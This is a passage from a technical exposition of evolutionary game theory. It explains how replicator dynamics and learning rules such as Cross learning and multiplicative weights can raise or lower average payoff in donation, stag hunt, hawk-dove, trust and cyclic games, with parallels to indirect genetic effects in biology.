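The entry $b_{ij}$ is half of what the two players earn together, so $B$ is the payoff matrix of an equal-payoff game in which they always split the total. The entry $c_{ij}$ is the amount one player gains and the other loses relative to an equal split. These transfers cancel across the population, so $x^{\top}Cx=0$ and the average payoff is $x^{\top}Bx$. But selection acts on what each agent earns, which includes the transfers.

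Since $Ax+A^{\top}x=2Bx$, the rate of change is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Bx+Cx,\;2Bx)=2\,\mathrm{Var}(Bx)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Bx,Cx).$$

Without transfers, only the variance remains. If transfers favour strategies that reduce the joint payoff, the covariance is negative and can outweigh the variance.

Bratus and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign before the cross term between $B$ and $C$, but the donation game shows that it must be a plus. With $b=3$, $c=1$ and half the population cooperating, $\mathrm{Var}(Bx)=0.25$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(Bx,Cx)=-0.5$. With a plus sign, the formula gives a rate of $-0.5$. This matches the direct calculation, since the share of cooperators falls at a rate of 0.25 and the average payoff is twice that share. The minus sign gives $+1.5$, which would mean that defection makes the population richer.

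The later edition combining Chapters 1 to 4, which Bratus and colleagues say supersedes the separate chapter, still has the minus sign. In both versions, the next line of the derivation rewrites the rate in a form that implies a plus, but loses a factor of two. The condition they draw from it is sound because it concerns only the sign of the rate. When payoffs are positive, each strategy can be given the weight $v_i=x_i\pi_i/\bar\pi$, which is the share it would have after one round of proportional copying. The average payoff is not falling if the mean of $(Bx)_i$ under these weights is at least the current average.

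### The stag hunt

In the donation game the average only ever falls. In other games it can fall for a while and then recover. Consider a stag hunt in which hunting hare always pays 3, a little more than in the version given earlier:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

If a share $x$ hunt stag, they earn $4x$ each and hare hunters earn 3. Stag hunters do better only when they make up more than three quarters of the population. The average is $4x^2-3x+3$, and it changes at the rate

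$$x(1-x)(4x-3)(8x-3).$$

When stag hunters make up more than three quarters of the population, both brackets are positive and the average payoff rises towards 4. Between three eighths and three quarters, their share shrinks and the average falls. Below three eighths, their share still shrinks, but the average rises.

When a fraction $x$ of agents hunt stag, an agent who switches from stag to hare gains $3-4x$, and others lose $4x$ on average because stag hunters who meet that agent now get nothing. When 70% hunt stag, the agent gains 0.2 and others lose 2.8. When only 20% hunt stag, the agent gains 2.2 and others lose 0.8, because the agent meets fewer stag hunters.

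Here is the path from 70% stag hunters, with copying in proportion to payoff:

| Generation | Share hunting stag | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 2.64 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 2.44 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 2.55 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 2.82 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 2.98 |

The average payoff falls for seven generations and doesn't pass its starting value until the tenth. It finishes at 3, slightly above where it began but well below the 4 that everyone would earn by hunting stag. Measuring the average only at the beginning and end would show an improvement, or a decline if the run stopped at generation 7, but neither result would show that the population had been just short of the threshold for the better outcome.

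### Hawk-dove

Suppose two animals compete for a prize worth 2, and losing a fight costs 4 in injuries. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects $(2-4)/2=-1$. A hawk who meets a dove takes the whole prize, and two doves share it. With hawks in the first row, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is also the example that Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, uses for this game. If a share $y$ are hawks, the average is $1-2y^2$, so more hawks always means a lower average. But hawks earn more than doves whenever they are fewer than half, and less whenever they are more than half. The population therefore settles at half hawks, where everyone earns 0.5.

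Whether selection raises or lowers the average payoff depends only on the starting share of hawks. The average falls from 0.98 to 0.5 when the population starts with 10% hawks, and rises from $-0.62$ to 0.5 when it starts with 90%. The game, the copying rule and the final state are the same in both cases.

At the equilibrium, hawks and doves earn the same average payoff, but animals that meet a dove earn 1.5 on average, while those that meet a hawk lose 0.5. Replacing a few hawks with doves would therefore raise the population's average payoff, but selection doesn't favor the change because no individual does better by being a dove.

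According to Bratus and colleagues, an equilibrium with every strategy in use is a flat point of the average payoff only if $Cx=0$ there, which means that each strategy earns what its opponents earn. This rarely holds, as they show with a ring of three strategies. Strategy 1 earns 0.25 against strategy 3, strategy 2 earns 0.30 against strategy 1, strategy 3 earns 0.35 against strategy 2, and all other payoffs are zero. The stable equilibrium has shares of about 33%, 28% and 39%, and an average payoff of 0.0981. The highest possible average is 0.1010, at shares of 27%, 38% and 35%. A population that starts at those shares moves away from them, because strategy 3 earns more there than the others do. For this ring, the equilibrium and the best point coincide only if the three nonzero payoffs are equal.

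The same chapter also claims that an evolutionarily stable equilibrium is always a local maximum of average payoff. This can't be right if the term has its usual meaning. Hofbauer and Sigmund call a mixture evolutionarily stable if it earns more against every nearby population than that population earns against itself. In hawk-dove, the half-and-half mixture meets this definition, since against a population with a share $y$ of hawks it earns $2(y-\tfrac12)^2$ more than the population does. Yet the average payoff rises if hawks become slightly rarer. The ring of three strategies is another counterexample.

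### Why a function that always rises is not the average payoff

Game theorists often prove that a learning process settles down by finding a potential function, a single number that rises with every profitable change of strategy. Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, shows that every game with one population and two strategies has one. If $x$ is the share of strategy 1, it is

$$P(x)=\int_0^x\bigl(\pi_1(t)-\pi_2(t)\bigr)\,dt.$$

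The prisoner's dilemma therefore has a potential function that rises until everyone defects, which leaves the players worse off than if everyone had cooperated. The rising potential could be mistaken for a rising average payoff.

In the donation game the payoff difference is always $-c$, so the potential is $-cx$, while the average payoff is $(b-c)x$. As cooperation disappears, the potential rises and the average falls. The table compares the two in all three games, with $b=3$, $c=1$ and no baseline:

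| Game and starting point | Potential, start to end | Average payoff, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game, 90% cooperators | −0.90 to 0 | 1.80 to 0 |
| Stag hunt, 70% hunting stag | −1.12 to 0 | 2.86 to 3, by way of 2.44 |
| Hawk-dove, 10% hawks | 0.09 to 0.25 | 0.98 to 0.50 |
| Hawk-dove, 90% hawks | 0.09 to 0.25 | −0.62 to 0.50 |

The two hawk-dove populations have the same potential at the start and at the end, although the average payoff falls in one and rises in the other. In the stag hunt, the potential is 0 if everyone hunts hare and $-1$ if everyone hunts stag, so the worse outcome has the higher potential.

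The potential measures only what agents gain by switching at the moment they switch. Under the replicator dynamics it rises at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(Ax)$, so it is a running total of the variance term. It leaves out the covariance, which contains the effects on other agents. In the donation game that begins with 90% cooperators, the variance term adds up to 0.9 over the whole decline and the covariance to $-2.7$, so the average payoff falls by 1.8.

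Hofbauer and Sigmund show that adding the same number to every entry in one column of $A$ leaves the replicator dynamics unchanged, which explains why the potential can omit so much. A column lists what different strategies earn against the same opponent, so every strategy gets the same bonus for meeting that opponent and none gains an advantage over another. But the addition changes the average payoff, by an amount that grows with the number of such opponents.

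In the donation game, subtracting $b$ from the cooperators' column gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}b-c&-c\\b&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}-c&-c\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the benefit has vanished from the game. Under the replicator dynamics, cooperation declines at the same speed whether it gives the other player 3 or 300.

Adding suitable constants to the columns of the payoff matrix turns any two-strategy game into an equal-payoff game with the same dynamics. For example, subtracting 3 from the first column of the stag hunt leaves 1 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. By the theorem for equal-payoff games, selection always raises the average payoff in this altered game, but the agents are playing the original one. Half of the altered game's average is the potential of the original stag hunt, up to a constant.

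With three or more strategies a potential need not exist. For a payoff matrix, Sandholm's test is that, for every three strategies,

$$a_{ij}+a_{jk}+a_{ki}=a_{ik}+a_{kj}+a_{ji}.$$

In rock-paper-scissors one side is 3 and the other is $-3$, so the game has no potential, and populations that play it can cycle.

Traffic is an example where the potential has long been used in practice. Suppose one road always takes an hour and another takes $u$ hours when a share $u$ of drivers use it. If almost everyone starts on the slow road, drivers keep moving to the other one, because it is faster until everyone is on it. The average journey time falls from 60 minutes to 45 when drivers are evenly divided, then climbs back to 60, while the potential rises throughout.

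Sandholm's 2015 survey notes that potential and average payoff are "generally unrelated" in such congestion games. They are proportional in some special cases, for instance when every road's delay is a multiple of the same power of its traffic. The survey also cites a result by Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos that if delays increase in a straight line with traffic, total delay at equilibrium is at most four thirds of the minimum. The two-road example reaches that limit. The donation game has no comparable limit, because its equilibrium payoff is zero however large $b-c$ is.

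Sandholm also describes how a planner could make the potential and the average coincide. The planner adds to each agent's payoff the effect that its strategy has on everyone else, so in a matrix game the reward becomes $\pi_i+g_i$ instead of $\pi_i$. If agents copy one another in proportion to this combined reward, the average of the original payoffs rises at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(\pi+g)$. In the donation game, cooperators then do better than defectors by $b-c$, and cooperation takes over. The planner must be able to measure these effects and control the rewards.

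### Social effects in biology

Biologists reached the same result by studying animals and plants whose genes affect the fitness of their neighbours. They call the influence of one individual's genes on another's traits an indirect genetic effect. Here, $\pi$ reflects a strategy's direct effect on the individual using it, and $g$ reflects its indirect effect on others.

Fisher and McAdam (2019), in *Indirect genetic effects clarify how traits can evolve*, discuss traits that we would expect to spread without any increase in mean fitness. Weapons are an obvious example. Suppose that a weapon transfers $w$ units of fitness from an opponent to its bearer but also lowers the bearer's fitness by $k$, with $w$ greater than $k$. Armed animals are then $w-k$ fitter than unarmed ones, and their opponents lose $w$. If a share $y$ are armed, mean fitness changes at the rate $-k(w-k)\,y(1-y)$. When $k=0$,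 weapons spread without changing the mean, because each gain matches a loss. When $k>0$, they still spread, and once every animal is armed, each is worse off by $k$ than if none were. The interaction is then a donation game in which staying unarmed is cooperation.

The review *Natural and human‐induced environmental changes and their effects on adaptive potential* reports that when indirect effects are negatively correlated with direct ones, a population's response to selection "can be reduced, removed or even reversed". For mean fitness, the response is reduced when the slope $\beta$ is between 0 and $-1$, removed when it is exactly $-1$, and reversed when it is below $-1$.

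Breeders have seen such failures in practice. The usual model of selective breeding treats an animal's trait as the sum of its own genetic value and an environmental part. This model has produced large improvements, but according to *Indirect genetic effects and inbreeding*, populations sometimes haven't responded as it predicts, especially in traits connected with behaviour, and in one case selection for survival increased mortality. The paper also warns fish farmers that fast-growing fish may be more aggressive and competitive, and that competition lowers productivity. This is better evidence than a mathematical example that the covariance term can matter, although selective breeding doesn't match the replicator model exactly because breeders choose which animals reproduce.

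According to *The stagnation paradox*, Fisher and McAdam "arguably 'rediscovered'" the familiar fact that a group's performance can deteriorate as its members evolve to outcompete one another. The paper compares this effect to the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals each profit from overusing a shared resource until all of them suffer. On this account, Fisher and McAdam's contribution was to fit the fact into the Price equation, where the term for changes in each type's fitness is usually not zero if one animal's success harms others.

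Fisher and McAdam also want to reserve the word "adaptation" for changes that improve a population's mean fitness, which would exclude costly weapons. Many biologists use the word for any trait that selection favours. Both sides accept that traits like costly weapons spread, but they disagree about whether to call them adaptations.

David Queller developed a related approach that starts from the outcome of an interaction. *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model* describes a joint phenotype as a trait that two parties produce together, such as the chance that a predator catches its prey or the amount of food that a cuckoo chick gets from its host. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* summarises Queller's result: the change in a joint phenotype is each party's genetic variance multiplied by the strength of selection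 on that party, summed over both parties. If the two contributions were equal and opposite, the outcome would stay the same while both parties kept evolving, just as a zero-sum average stays fixed while the shares of strategies change.

Some biologists have tried to preserve the idea that selection increases fitness by redefining fitness. William Hamilton, who founded the theory of kin selection in the 1960s, proposed inclusive fitness, which adds up an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of others, weighting each effect on another individual by how closely related the two are. Bijma (2010), in *Fisher's fundamental theorem of inclusive fitness and the change in fitness*, concludes that Ronald Fisher's theorem describes an increase in this quantity and not in an individual's direct fitness. When unrelated individuals meet at random, the weight on others is zero. A defector's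 inclusive fitness then includes its own gain from not cooperating but omits the harm it does, so selection can favour higher inclusive fitness while everybody's actual reproduction declines. *The purpose of adaptation* illustrates this with a model of selfishness in which selection by itself raises average fitness, but the deteriorating social environment lowers it by more. Bijma finds that interaction between relatives allows the variation from social effects to raise fitness, because selection then depends partly on effects on others.

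In a simulation, a falling average may do no harm beyond the lower payoffs themselves, because the replicator dynamics track only each type's share of the population and still work when every payoff is negative. But a living population also has to replace its members. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* points out that a population needs high absolute mean fitness to be viable, and that mean fitness is hard to predict when a type's success depends on how common it is. In some models, selection for competitive traits lowers mean fitness until the population dies out, which biologists call evolutionary suicide.

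## What if the players have different roles, or the population never settles?

So far, agents have drawn their opponents from their own population. But in some interactions the players have different roles, such as buyers and sellers, or attackers and defenders of computer networks. The usual model, described in *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017), gives each role its own population. Agents copy others in their own role and play only against agents in the other role. A population's average payoff can therefore change when the other population adapts, even if its own members stay the same.

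### Two populations

Let $x$ hold the shares of the strategies in population one and $y$ those in population two. The matrix $A$ lists what members of population one earn and $B$ what members of population two earn, each with the agent's own strategy first. The replicator dynamics become

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\left[(Ay)_i-x^{\top}Ay\right],\qquad \frac{dy_j}{dt}=y_j\left[(Bx)_j-y^{\top}Bx\right].$$

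Population one's average is $x^{\top}Ay$. By the product rule, as in the case of one population, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,x^{\top}Ay=\mathrm{Var}_x(Ay)+\mathrm{Cov}_y(Bx,\,A^{\top}x).$$

The variance is taken over the strategies in population one and is never negative. The covariance is taken over the strategies in population two, between what each strategy earns, $(Bx)_j$, and what it leaves for population one, $(A^{\top}x)_j$. If the strategies spreading among sellers leave buyers with less, the covariance lowers the buyers' average, however well the buyers adapt.

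If both players always receive the same payoff, then $B=A^{\top}$ and the covariance is the variance in population two. The average rises at a rate equal to the sum of the two variances, so Fisher's guarantee also holds for equal-payoff games with two roles. If one player's gain is the other's loss, then $B=-A^{\top}$ and the rate is $\mathrm{Var}_x(Ay)-\mathrm{Var}_y(Bx)$, so the population with more payoff variance gains at the other's expense. Each population's average can change, though the two always sum to zero, whereas the average of a symmetric zero-sum game in a single population is always zero.

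### A trust game

An investor decides whether to hand money to a trustee, who then either returns it with a share of the profit or keeps everything. If the investor doesn't invest, both get 0. If the trustee returns the investment, each gets 1. If the trustee keeps it, the investor gets −1 and the trustee gets 2. Let $x$ now be the share of investors who invest and $y$ the share of trustees who return the money. The average payoff is $x(2y-1)$ for investors and $x(2-y)$ for trustees, so the two averages add up to $x(1+y)$.

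Investing pays if more than half of the trustees return the money. Keeping always pays a trustee more, by $x$. Under the replicator dynamics,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(2y-1),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-x\,y(1-y).$$

The product $(1-x)\,y\,(1-y)$ stays constant along every path, which makes the whole course easy to calculate. Here it is from a start at which 90% invest and 90% return:

| Trustees who return | Investors who invest | Investors' average | Trustees' average | Total |
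|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 96% | 0.00 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 90% | −0.72 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 54% | −0.52 | 1.07 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 9% | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.9% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At first the total rises slightly, to 1.72, because investing is still profitable and more investors do it. Meanwhile, trustees learn to keep the money. For each investment, a trustee who switches gains 1 and the investor loses 2, so the total then falls. When half of the trustees return the money, investing and abstaining pay the same, so the variance among investors is zero. Their average payoff is still falling at a rate of 0.46, entirely because of the covariance term.

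After that point investors lose money, but only 4% of them abstain, so the others have few abstainers to copy and withdraw slowly. For a long time trustees do better than they did at the start. Then the investors leave, and the trustees' average payoff falls from about 1.7 to 0. Measuring only the trustees halfway through would have made it look as if the population was learning successfully.

Once nobody invests, trustees earn the same whether they keep or return, so selection no longer favors either choice. If random copying then led more than half of trustees to return, investing would again earn more than not investing.

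Trust can still collapse when agents play both roles, even though each agent then suffers from the habits it spreads. Hofbauer and Sigmund model this case by assigning roles at random, so a strategy is a pair of choices, one for each role. If the two choices are statistically independent across the population at the start, they stay independent, and the equations differ from those for two populations only in speed. With equal chances of each role, trust then collapses along the path in the table at half the speed.

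### Roles can also raise the average

In the hawk-dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, a single population settles at half hawks, with an average payoff of 0.5. The outcome changes if owners of a territory only ever meet intruders. If hawks are slightly more common among owners, intruders do better as doves, which makes it more profitable for owners to be hawks. The difference grows until all the owners are hawks and all the intruders are doves. The reverse happens if hawks start out more common among intruders. In either case nobody fights, and one side earns 2 while the other earns 0, so the average is 1, twice what the single population reaches.

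The half-and-half mixture is still an equilibrium when there are two roles, but the population no longer returns to it after a disturbance. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009) explain why in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*. They call a game stable if, when agents switch strategies, the payoffs of the strategies they adopt never improve more than those of the strategies they abandon. They prove that when agents don't interact within their own population, this condition can hold only as an equality, so payoffs don't push the agents back towards a mixture. In a single population, more hawks lower the payoff to hawks, whereas with separate roles, more hawks among owners affect only the intruders' payoffs.

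Hofbauer and Sigmund report that, under the replicator dynamics of two populations, an equilibrium attracts every nearby state only if each population plays a single strategy and would do worse by changing it. A mixed equilibrium therefore can't attract all nearby states, and if the game has no equilibrium in single strategies that meets this condition, the populations may keep changing forever.

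Attackers and defenders can easily end up in this position. Suppose there are two identical servers, and each attacker picks one to attack while each defender picks one to guard. An attacker earns 1 if the defender it meets is guarding the other server and −1 if not, and the defender earns the opposite. If 80% of attackers start with the first server and defenders are evenly split, defenders shift towards the first server, attackers then shift to the second, defenders follow, and so on. The attackers' average payoff keeps swinging between −0.2 and 0.2, so neither side makes lasting progress even though both keep adapting.

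*A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) splits any finite game into a potential game and a harmonic game. In a harmonic game, the players' incentives to move towards any outcome and away from it cancel out. The server game is purely harmonic. The dynamics converge in potential games, but in harmonic games almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Like a potential function, the decomposition can show whether players will settle but not how much they will earn.

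### What a cycle pays on average

If the average payoff never settles, we can still take its mean over a long time. For many cycles, this mean exactly equals what the population would earn at the mixed equilibrium, even though the population never reaches it.

The proof is short. For a single population, dividing the replicator equation by $x_i$ turns its left side into the rate of change of $\log x_i$. Taking the mean from time 0 to time $T$ gives

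$$\frac{\log x_i(T)-\log x_i(0)}{T}=\frac1T\int_0^T\left[(Ax)_i-x^{\top}Ax\right]dt.$$

If no strategy's share ever falls below some fixed positive level, $\log x_i$ stays bounded and the left side shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. In the long run, every strategy therefore earns the same on average as the population. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, a strategy's average payoff over time equals its payoff against the time-averaged population. All strategies earn the same against that population, so it is an equilibrium with every strategy in use. Hofbauer and Sigmund state the result for games in which the dynamics keep every strategy away from extinction. Such games have exactly one equilibrium of this kind, so the shares and the payoff average to their values at that equilibrium. The same argument works for two populations, and in the server game the attackers' long-run mean is zero.

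The ring of three strategies with payoffs of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 is a hypercycle, a model of molecules in which each kind helps the next one copy itself. The population spirals in towards its equilibrium, and the average payoff swings above and below 0.098 by less and less until it settles there, although 0.101 is attainable. By the theorem, no path that starts with all three kinds present can sustain a mean of 0.101.

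The replicator dynamics can have a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts the paths around it, with four strategies but never with three. Bratus and colleagues give an example with four strategies arranged in a ring. Each earns 1 against the one before it, loses $\mu$ against the one opposite, and earns nothing otherwise. The average payoff is $(1-\mu)/4$ at the equilibrium, where all four have equal shares, and 0.25 when the population is split evenly between two neighbours. For $\mu$ between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is unstable, and the population approaches a limit cycle around it.

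When $\mu=0.5$, the average payoff at equilibrium is 0.125. If nearly everyone plays strategy 2, the average is close to 0, because strategy 2 gets a payoff of 0 against itself. Strategy 3 does well against strategy 2 and spreads, and the average climbs towards 0.25 as the two approach equal shares. Selection continues to spread strategy 3 past that point, which lowers the average again, and then strategy 4 spreads. Selection drives every rise and fall in the average this way. On the limit cycle, all four strategies stay in use, so the average never quite reaches 0.25, and its mean over time is 0.125.

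### When the cycle runs to the edge

The theorem fails if shares fall towards zero, because $\log x_i$ then has no lower limit. The simplest example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 0.55, a tie earns 0 and a loss earns −1. At the equilibrium of equal shares, players average −0.15. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the population spirals away from this point towards the boundary, where one action after another makes up almost the whole population and most games are ties. Each such phase lasts longer than the one before, so the long-run mean payoff approaches 0, which is higher than the payoff at the equilibrium.

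The benefit in that game is small. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, by Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, presents a game where it can be arbitrarily large. Three players sit in a ring, and each chooses heads or tails. A player's payoff depends only on its own choice and that of the player before it. Matching earns 0, heads against tails earns 1, and tails against heads earns $M$.

The only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability $1/(M+1)$. With $M=7$, all three then play tails in 67% of rounds and earn nothing. Their total payoff averages $3M/(M+1)$, or 2.625, per round. Whenever the three choices are not all the same, the players earn $M$, 1 and 0 in some order, for a total of $M+1$, or 8. The equilibrium average falls well short of this because the players randomise independently and so often all make the same choice.

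Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, if $M$ is at least 7 and the three players don't all start with exactly the same probability of heads, players who follow the replicator dynamics approach a cycle through the six outcomes in which one choice differs from the other two. The total payoff approaches $M+1$, the highest possible. In the proof, the total rises as long as it is no higher than at the equilibrium. Above that level it can rise or fall, but the product of $x_i^M(1-x_i)$ over the three players, where $x_i$ is the probability of heads, steadily decreases to zero. The path therefore approaches the boundary, where the time-average theorem no longer applies.

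*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes the game as a modified version of Jordan's older example of learning that fails to converge. The game was built to prove a point, and cycling isn't good in general. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe earlier work on a cruder process in which players take turns switching to their best response. In some games, this leads to cycles that are vastly worse than any equilibrium.

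A more ordinary example is two firms that sell the same product and compete on price. In the textbook equilibrium, both charge what the product costs them and make no profit. Ligett and Piliouras, in *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, cite a proof that learning firms can instead make significant profits. This raises the firms' average payoff, but customers pay higher prices.

### What no-regret learning promises

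These results concern one learning rule, but a broader theory covers every rule that has no regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned in total by playing the best single option in every round, against the same moves by the others. A rule has no regret if the player's regret per round shrinks to zero as play continues.

The replicator dynamics meet this condition because of the equation behind the time-average theorem. When that equation is applied to one player's probabilities, an option's advantage over what the player earned adds up to $\log x_i(T)-\log x_i(0)$. A probability is at most 1, so $\log x_i(T)$ is at most 0. If the player starts with equal probabilities on $n$ options, its regret therefore cannot exceed $\log n$, however long it plays. Legacci and colleagues give this bound for exponential weights, a common learning algorithm that follows the replicator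 dynamics in continuous time. The algorithm makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its past payoff.

A player without regret earns at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In the ring of three players, this guarantee is $M/(M+1)$, the same as the equilibrium payoff, so learners do at least as well as the equilibrium in the long run. In the donation game, however, players without regret must almost stop cooperating, and their average payoff goes to 0. A player who cooperates in a tenth of all rounds, for example, has a regret of $c/10$ per round, because defecting would have saved the cost $c$ each time.

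Bounds on total payoff need a further condition on the game. The price of anarchy compares the best possible total with the worst total at equilibrium. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) showed that most known bounds on it also hold, with the same numbers, for no-regret learners, even if the learners never settle.

The condition he uses is called smoothness. Write $C(s)$ for the total cost of an outcome $s$, $C_i$ for player $i$'s share of it, and $s^*$ for the best outcome. Suppose that each player in turn switches alone to its part in $s^*$ while the others stay where they are. The game is smooth if, for some numbers $\lambda$ and $\kappa<1$ and every outcome $s$,

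$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\le \lambda\,C(s^*)+\kappa\,C(s).$$

$s_{-i}$ stands for the choices of everyone except $i$. If player $i$ has no regret, its average cost is at most what it would have been had $i$ always played $s_i^*$. Summing over the players and applying the inequality shows that the average total cost is at most $\lambda\,C(s^*)$ plus $\kappa$ times itself, so it is at most $\lambda/(1-\kappa)$ times the optimum. In traffic games where each driver takes up a noticeable part of the road and delays grow linearly with traffic, the inequality holds with $\lambda=5/3$ and $\kappa=1/3$. Drivers without regret then spend at most 2.5 times the minimum total time on the road.

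For auctions, *Learning in Games* (2016) reports that the factor is typically 1.58 or 2, so bidders without regret achieve at least 63% or 50% of the best possible welfare. Welfare in an auction includes the seller's revenue, so the bidders may still earn little. *Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds games in which players choose where to build facilities to the list. All these games limit how much one player's choice can reduce the total. The trust game, like the donation game, has no such limit, because everyone earns zero at equilibrium.

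The guarantee covers the worst case, and a particular learning rule can do far better. Ligett and Piliouras point out that the worst no-regret play can't be better than the worst equilibrium, because players at that equilibrium also have no regret. A stronger guarantee requires analyzing a specific rule in a specific game, as in the ring of three. The benchmark also becomes weak if the game itself changes, because even the best fixed option may do badly overall. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that learners who measure themselves against a changing sequence of options can have better welfare guarantees in such games.

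Learners also have no fast, general way to reach an equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) uses the difficulty of the underlying computation to derive lower bounds on the number of rounds they need. These bounds hold even in two-player games where the players know all the payoffs in advance and can coordinate fully.

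## Do learning agents follow the same rule as copied strategies?

Regret bounds limit how badly learners can do in the long run, but they don't show whether the average payoff rises or falls along the way. Most modern agents learn from their own rewards instead of copying one another, so the formula for copied strategies may not apply to them. However, several simple learning rules do follow the replicator equation when they change behaviour in small steps. Wellman and colleagues credit this result to several researchers, including the economists Börgers and Sarin in 1997.

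### Copying after a single game

The replicator equation describes the shares of strategies in a large population without specifying who copies whom. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives one copying rule that produces it. Every agent plays one game against a random opponent. A randomly chosen agent then compares its payoff with another agent's, and if the other earned more, it switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. As the population grows without limit, the shares come to follow the replicator dynamics, apart from their overall speed.

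In a donation game with $b=3$ and $c=1$, where half the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 2 or −1 and a defector earns 3 or 0, depending on whether the other agent cooperates. A defector copies a cooperator only if the defector earned 0 and the cooperator earned 2. In the other three cases, the cooperator may copy the defector. If we weight each case by the difference in payoffs, three cooperators switch to defection, on average, for every defector who switches to cooperation. Luck can still increase cooperation briefly in a population of ten, but in a population of a million it averages out and cooperation declines smoothly.

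Fontanari also shows that the match holds only if the probability of copying is proportional to the payoff difference. The Fermi rule, a popular alternative, uses an S-shaped curve, so very large differences count for little more than moderate ones. This can reverse the outcome. In the earlier stag hunt, hunting stag pays 4 or 0 and hunting hare always pays 3. If 60% hunt stag, a stag hunter earns more than a hare hunter in 60% of comparisons. Agents who copy anyone with a higher payoff, whatever the margin, will therefore all end up hunting stag and earning 4. Under proportional copying, a failed stag hunt counts three times as much as a successful one, because it pays 3 less than hare, while a success pays only 1 more. The same population then ends up hunting hare and earning 3.

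### Learning from one's own rewards

A learner can follow the replicator equation with nobody to copy. In the rule that Börgers and Sarin studied, called Cross learning, an agent plays each action $i$ with some probability $x_i$. After playing action $i$ and receiving a payoff $u$ between 0 and 1, it makes that action more likely and the others less likely:

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\alpha u\,(1-x_i),\qquad x_j\leftarrow x_j-\alpha u\,x_j\quad (j\neq i).$$

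Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Let $u_i$ be the expected payoff of action $i$. Averaging over the actions that the agent might have played, the expected change in $x_i$ is

$$\alpha\,x_i\Bigl[u_i-\sum_j x_j u_j\Bigr],$$

which is the replicator equation with the learner's own average payoff in place of the population's. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the random path of learning converges to the replicator path over any fixed stretch of time as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero.

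Under this rule, no outcome makes an agent less likely to repeat its last action. Suppose two agents each cooperate half the time in the donation game, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and $\alpha=0.1$. If both cooperate, each agent's probability of cooperating rises to 53.75%. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 and stays at 50%, while the defector drops to 45%. If both defect, both drop to 48.75%. These four results average about 49.4%, so cooperation declines because defection is reinforced more.

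The exponential-weights algorithm, also known as multiplicative weights, reaches the same equation by a different route. If $z_i$ is the running total of what option $i$ has paid, or would have paid, then

$$\log x_i=z_i-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

In continuous time, $z_i$ grows at a rate equal to the option's current payoff. Differentiating $\log x_i$ shows that it grows at a rate equal to that payoff minus the learner's average payoff, which is again the replicator equation. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) uses the dynamics in this form. Real programs update in rounds, and *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) obtains a replicator rule for rounds by replacing the exponentials with linear approximations. The exponential rule and this replicator rule therefore nearly agree when the learning rate is small.

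An agent's probability of choosing a strategy now corresponds to that strategy's share of a population. Two separate learners behave like two populations, so what one learns can lower the other's payoff. A single policy that plays against itself behaves like one population.

### Where the match breaks down

Large steps can turn a cycle into an outward spiral. In rock-paper-scissors, the replicator dynamics circle the equilibrium at a distance that is constant by a suitable measure. Garrido-Merchán ran two multiplicative-weights learners with a step size of 0.1, starting close to the equilibrium. After 2,000 steps they were far from it, and the first player's probability of choosing rock had fallen from 40% to 14%. Their payoffs still added up to zero, so a plot of the average payoff would have been flat and looked like convergence.

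Exploration also changes the equation. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action and tends to choose the better ones. A common version chooses action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i/\tau}$, where $Q_i$ is the estimated value and the temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. Garrido-Merchán describes a result for a variant that updates all the estimates at the same rate: it follows the replicator dynamics plus a term that pulls the probabilities towards equality. In the donation game, the learner settles at a probability of cooperating of

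$$\frac{1}{1+e^{c/\tau}}.$$

With $b=3$ and $c=\tau=1$, the agents cooperate 27% of the time, and the average payoff is 0.54 instead of 0. They cooperate only by accident, but this still benefits the other player.

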